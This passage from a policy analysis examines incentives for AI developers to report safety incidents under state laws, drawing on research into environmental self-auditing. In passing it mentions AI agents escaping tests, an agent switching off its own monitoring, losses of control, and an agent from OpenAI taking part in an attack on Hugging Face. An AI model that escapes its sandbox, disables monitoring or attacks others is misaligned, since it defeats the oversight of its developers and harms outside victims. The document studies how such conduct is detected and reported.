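- **p, the chance that the state discovers the silence and penalises it.** Assume 20%.
- **s, the penalty for silence.** The maximum is $1 million for a first violation in all three states, and $3 million for a later one in New York or Illinois. Assume that a court imposes the maximum.

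| Assumed p | Average cost of silence if s is $1 million | Average cost of silence if s is $3 million | Does the company report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $150,000 | No |
| 20% | $200,000 | $600,000 | Only if s is $3 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1.5 million | Yes |

The answer also depends heavily on r. If reporting cost only $100,000, the company would report at a 20% risk of being caught under either penalty. If it expected the report to lead to a $5 million lawsuit, it would stay silent even if it were certain to be caught, because both penalties are smaller than that. An incident reportable in all three states could bring three penalties, totalling $3 million for first violations. For a smaller frontier developer, s is zero, so any cost of reporting favours silence.

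Kaplow and Shavell suggest three reasons why people don't always confess in practice. The reduction in penalty for confessing may be too small, people may misjudge the risk or not realise what they have done, and some know they are unlikely to be found out. The last reason applies most to incidents that stay inside an AI company, such as an agent switching off its own monitoring.

### The decision whether to look

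In the model, people know what they have done, but a company often has to pay to find out. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) adds an earlier decision, in which a company chooses whether to investigate its own pollution before it chooses whether to fix what it finds. An investigation leaves behind documents and informed employees, which make the regulator more likely to learn of any problem the company doesn't fix.

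In Colorado, the Coors brewing company paid for a review of its brewery and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed the results, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that it would never have found on its own.

Suppose pollution does $1 million of harm, and the regulator has a 50% chance of detecting it if the company has investigated and a 25% chance if it has not. With a $2 million fine, a company that knows about the pollution expects to pay $1 million, which gives it the right incentive to clean up. A company that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $500,000. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that this difference discourages investigation in two ways. Investigating raises the expected fine for problems that are too expensive to fix. When the company finds a problem worth fixing, fixing it saves only the $500,000 the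 company would have expected to pay without investigating, which is less than the harm prevented.

A reporting duty that starts at discovery rewards ignorance even more than pollution law does, because a polluter can be fined for pollution it didn't know about. Under SB 53, a developer that never discovers an incident never owes a report, so the state can't penalise it for failing to file one, even if a victim later proves what happened.

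In a hypothetical case, monitoring a test would cost $300,000 and catch an escaped agent before it did $5 million of damage to other companies. Stopping the test would cost the developer $1 million in lost work, and reporting the escape would cost $500,000, as before. The three costs total $1.8 million, so preventing the damage would be worthwhile for society. But the developer would save money only if it expected to pay more than $1.8 million of the damage, which would require a better than 36% chance that the victims traced the attack to it and recovered all their losses.

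Developers have other reasons to monitor their models. An escaped agent can damage the developer's own systems, and a large developer in California must follow the procedures in its published safety framework. But the developer writes that framework, so it can promise to monitor only what it already wants to know about.

### What companies confessed to the EPA

In December 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy, which rewards companies for reporting their own violations. As Pfaff and Sanchirico describe the original terms, the EPA would waive the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of an offence if a company found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 10 days, corrected it within 60 days and met other conditions. A company that found the violation another way could get a 75% reduction. The policy excluded repeated violations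 and those that had caused or might cause serious harm.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often involved failures to report than pollution. The policy excluded violations that caused serious harm, which may explain part of this difference. Pfaff and Sanchirico also warned in 2000 that a company might disclose lesser problems to draw the regulator's attention away from worse ones. The number of disclosures is therefore a poor measure of how well such a policy works.

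In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) studied whether facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, behaved better after confessing violations. Facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves then had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, on average, and regulators scrutinised them less. Toffel and Short found strong evidence of both effects at facilities with clean records, but no such evidence at facilities with worse records.

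In the 2011 version of the study, Toffel and Short report that companies that disclosed improved both their compliance and environmental performance, and conclude that these companies had earned the lighter enforcement. The abstract does not repeat the earlier distinction between companies with good and bad records. But in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel found that companies with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves.

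These studies suggest that an AI regulator could give some credit to a careful developer that reports an incident, but should not ease its scrutiny of a developer whose agents keep escaping. They are weaker evidence that reporting itself makes companies improve, because a company that chose to report may already have decided to change. Toffel and Short treat voluntary disclosure as a signal, which is reliable only if a badly run company would lose too much by faking it. A regulator learns less about a company's character from a compulsory report, since careful and careless developers both have to file one.

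### Making it harder not to know

Required monitoring most directly addresses the temptation not to look. The Institute for Law & AI and OpenAI have each proposed a version of it for California. Arnold and Llerena would also set minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company couldn't avoid having to report by assessing risks carelessly. They favour periodic reports. The evaluation group METR and others argue that such reports would save time and remove the incentive to rush assessments just before a release.

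They also suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for finding and reporting a problem. But a regulator that received only anonymous reports couldn't tell which companies had repeated failures, and the environmental studies suggest that those companies need the most attention.

A monitoring rule works only if someone checks compliance. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies verify their claims. Illinois will require outside auditors, who could do some of this checking before anything goes wrong. Written procedures cannot show whether a company is able to detect an incident, so an auditor might stage a harmless escape and see whether the developer's staff noticed.

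If the regulator cannot observe how hard a company looked, Pfaff and Sanchirico propose setting the fine according to how the violation came to light. In their example, the regulator detects 30% of violations at companies that investigated and 15% at those that did not. A revealing internal document plays a part in 70% of the first group's cases and 20% of the second's. For a violation that does $3 million of harm, the fine would be $4 million if the regulator had such a document and $24 million if it did not. Either company then expects to pay $3 million, so looking no longer raises its expected fine. (The article's text puts the lower fine at one-third of the harm, but its equations balance only at one and a third times the harm.)

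Under the AI version, a developer would pay a smaller penalty when investigators relied on its own logs than when they had to reconstruct the incident from a victim's records. The higher fine in the example is eight times the largest penalty in the state laws, so legislators would have to raise the limits. Pfaff and Sanchirico also consider an extra fine for harm that a company would have fixed had it known, which punishes ignorance directly. To use this fine in an AI case, a regulator would need to know how much fixing the problem would have cost.

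New York's reporting clock starts once a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred, so the developer can't delay a report until its lawyers are certain. But a company that doesn't monitor its tests may never learn enough to start the clock. Starting it when a reasonably careful developer would have discovered the incident would close that gap, though courts would have to decide how much monitoring was reasonable.

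### Protecting companies that report promptly

Legislators can also make reporting cheaper. If $400,000 of the $500,000 cost in the first example came from the risk that the state would use the report as evidence, a promise not to do so would reduce r to $100,000. The company would then report even if it had only a 10% chance of a $1 million penalty. The California Report of 2025 suggested considering this kind of safe harbour, but SB 53 does not contain one.

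Guerrero and Innes, in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, tested legal protections for companies that audit themselves, using state-level data on American industries from 1989 to 2003. Some states had made companies' internal audits privileged, which limits their use as evidence, and some had granted immunity from penalties for violations that companies reported. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution by encouraging self-audits, but sweeping immunity increased it. A company that expects no penalty for any violation it reports has less reason to prevent violations.

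*Big Field, Small Potatoes* records critics' complaint that the EPA's policy was only a guideline and made no enforceable promise of a lower fine. The policy also excluded cases of serious harm. Copying that exclusion would be a mistake in California, because three of the four kinds of reportable incident require that someone has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has materialised, so most of the reports the state wants would get no protection.

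Earlier reports should earn larger rewards. Kaplow and Shavell argue that a confession deserves a large reduction in the penalty when the police have little evidence and a small one when they already have plenty. A developer saves investigators most of their work if it admits to an attack before the victim has traced it, but much less if it waits until the victim has matched the logs.

### Employees and victims

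Under SB 53, an employee who reasonably believes the company failed to report a critical safety incident can tell a government or law enforcement agency, and the company may not retaliate. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this also gives managers a reason to tell staff when the company has filed a report, so that nobody goes to the attorney general unnecessarily.

The more people know about an incident, the riskier it is for a company to hide it. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee who knows has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. If 20 employees know, the chance that at least one will report it is about 33%. If only three know, it is about 6%. A company that wants to hide an incident might therefore tell as few people as possible, even if involving more engineers could get the fault repaired sooner.

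The protection covers employees but not contractors, whom AI companies often hire to attack models in search of weaknesses or to evaluate their safety. It also excludes outside evaluation companies, which may be the first to see an agent escape. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, but up to $1 million for failing to report the incident. The institute thinks a fine as small as $10,000 will not deter a large developer, but an employee can also sue for damages and a court order.

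Victims have different incentives from developers, because they want help and may not care about the developer's reputation. Hugging Face announced the July attack five days before OpenAI admitted its part in it. But a victim may not know whose agent broke in, or may keep quiet to protect its own reputation. Many dangerous incidents also have no outside victim. California accepts reports from the public, but Cal OES does not have to review them. Requiring it to review reports from organisations that AI agents have attacked would be a small change and give officials a way to check for developers that had not reported an incident.

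### Whether fines this small matter

One objection to these calculations is that a large AI company worries far more about its reputation, staff and customers than about a $1 million penalty. Suppose that, in the first example, exposure of a cover-up would also cost the company $10 million in departing staff and lost business. At a 20% risk of exposure, silence would then cost $2.2 million on average, well above the $500,000 cost of a report, and the company would report even if the legal penalty were zero.

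The same concern can favour silence if reports are public, because the company would then be certain to lose the $50 million contract by disclosing. Suppose exposure would cost it the contract as well as the penalty and the extra $10 million, for a total of $61 million. With a 20% chance of exposure, the expected cost of silence would be $12.2 million. The company would do better to say nothing unless the chance of exposure were above about 82%.

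OpenAI's conduct in July 2026 fits both calculations. It disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack even though state officials did not think it had to report the incident. However, the victim had already announced the attack. Arnold and Llerena note that employees of OpenAI and its competitors raised many of the public questions about the attack. This suggests that employees could put pressure on a company, but does not show how many would leave over a concealed incident.

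Reputation was a weaker reason to report where no victim had spoken first. According to Xinhua's account of California's lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about one incident for every three losses of control it acknowledged to investigators. Short and Toffel similarly found that self-regulation by polluters can draw on an organisation's own sense of what is right, but can't replace enforcement that companies fear.

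The objection is also weaker where the fines are larger. For a company that could be fined €600 million under the EU's AI Act, even a 1% chance of that fine has an expected cost of €6 million, roughly double the largest penalty in the state laws.
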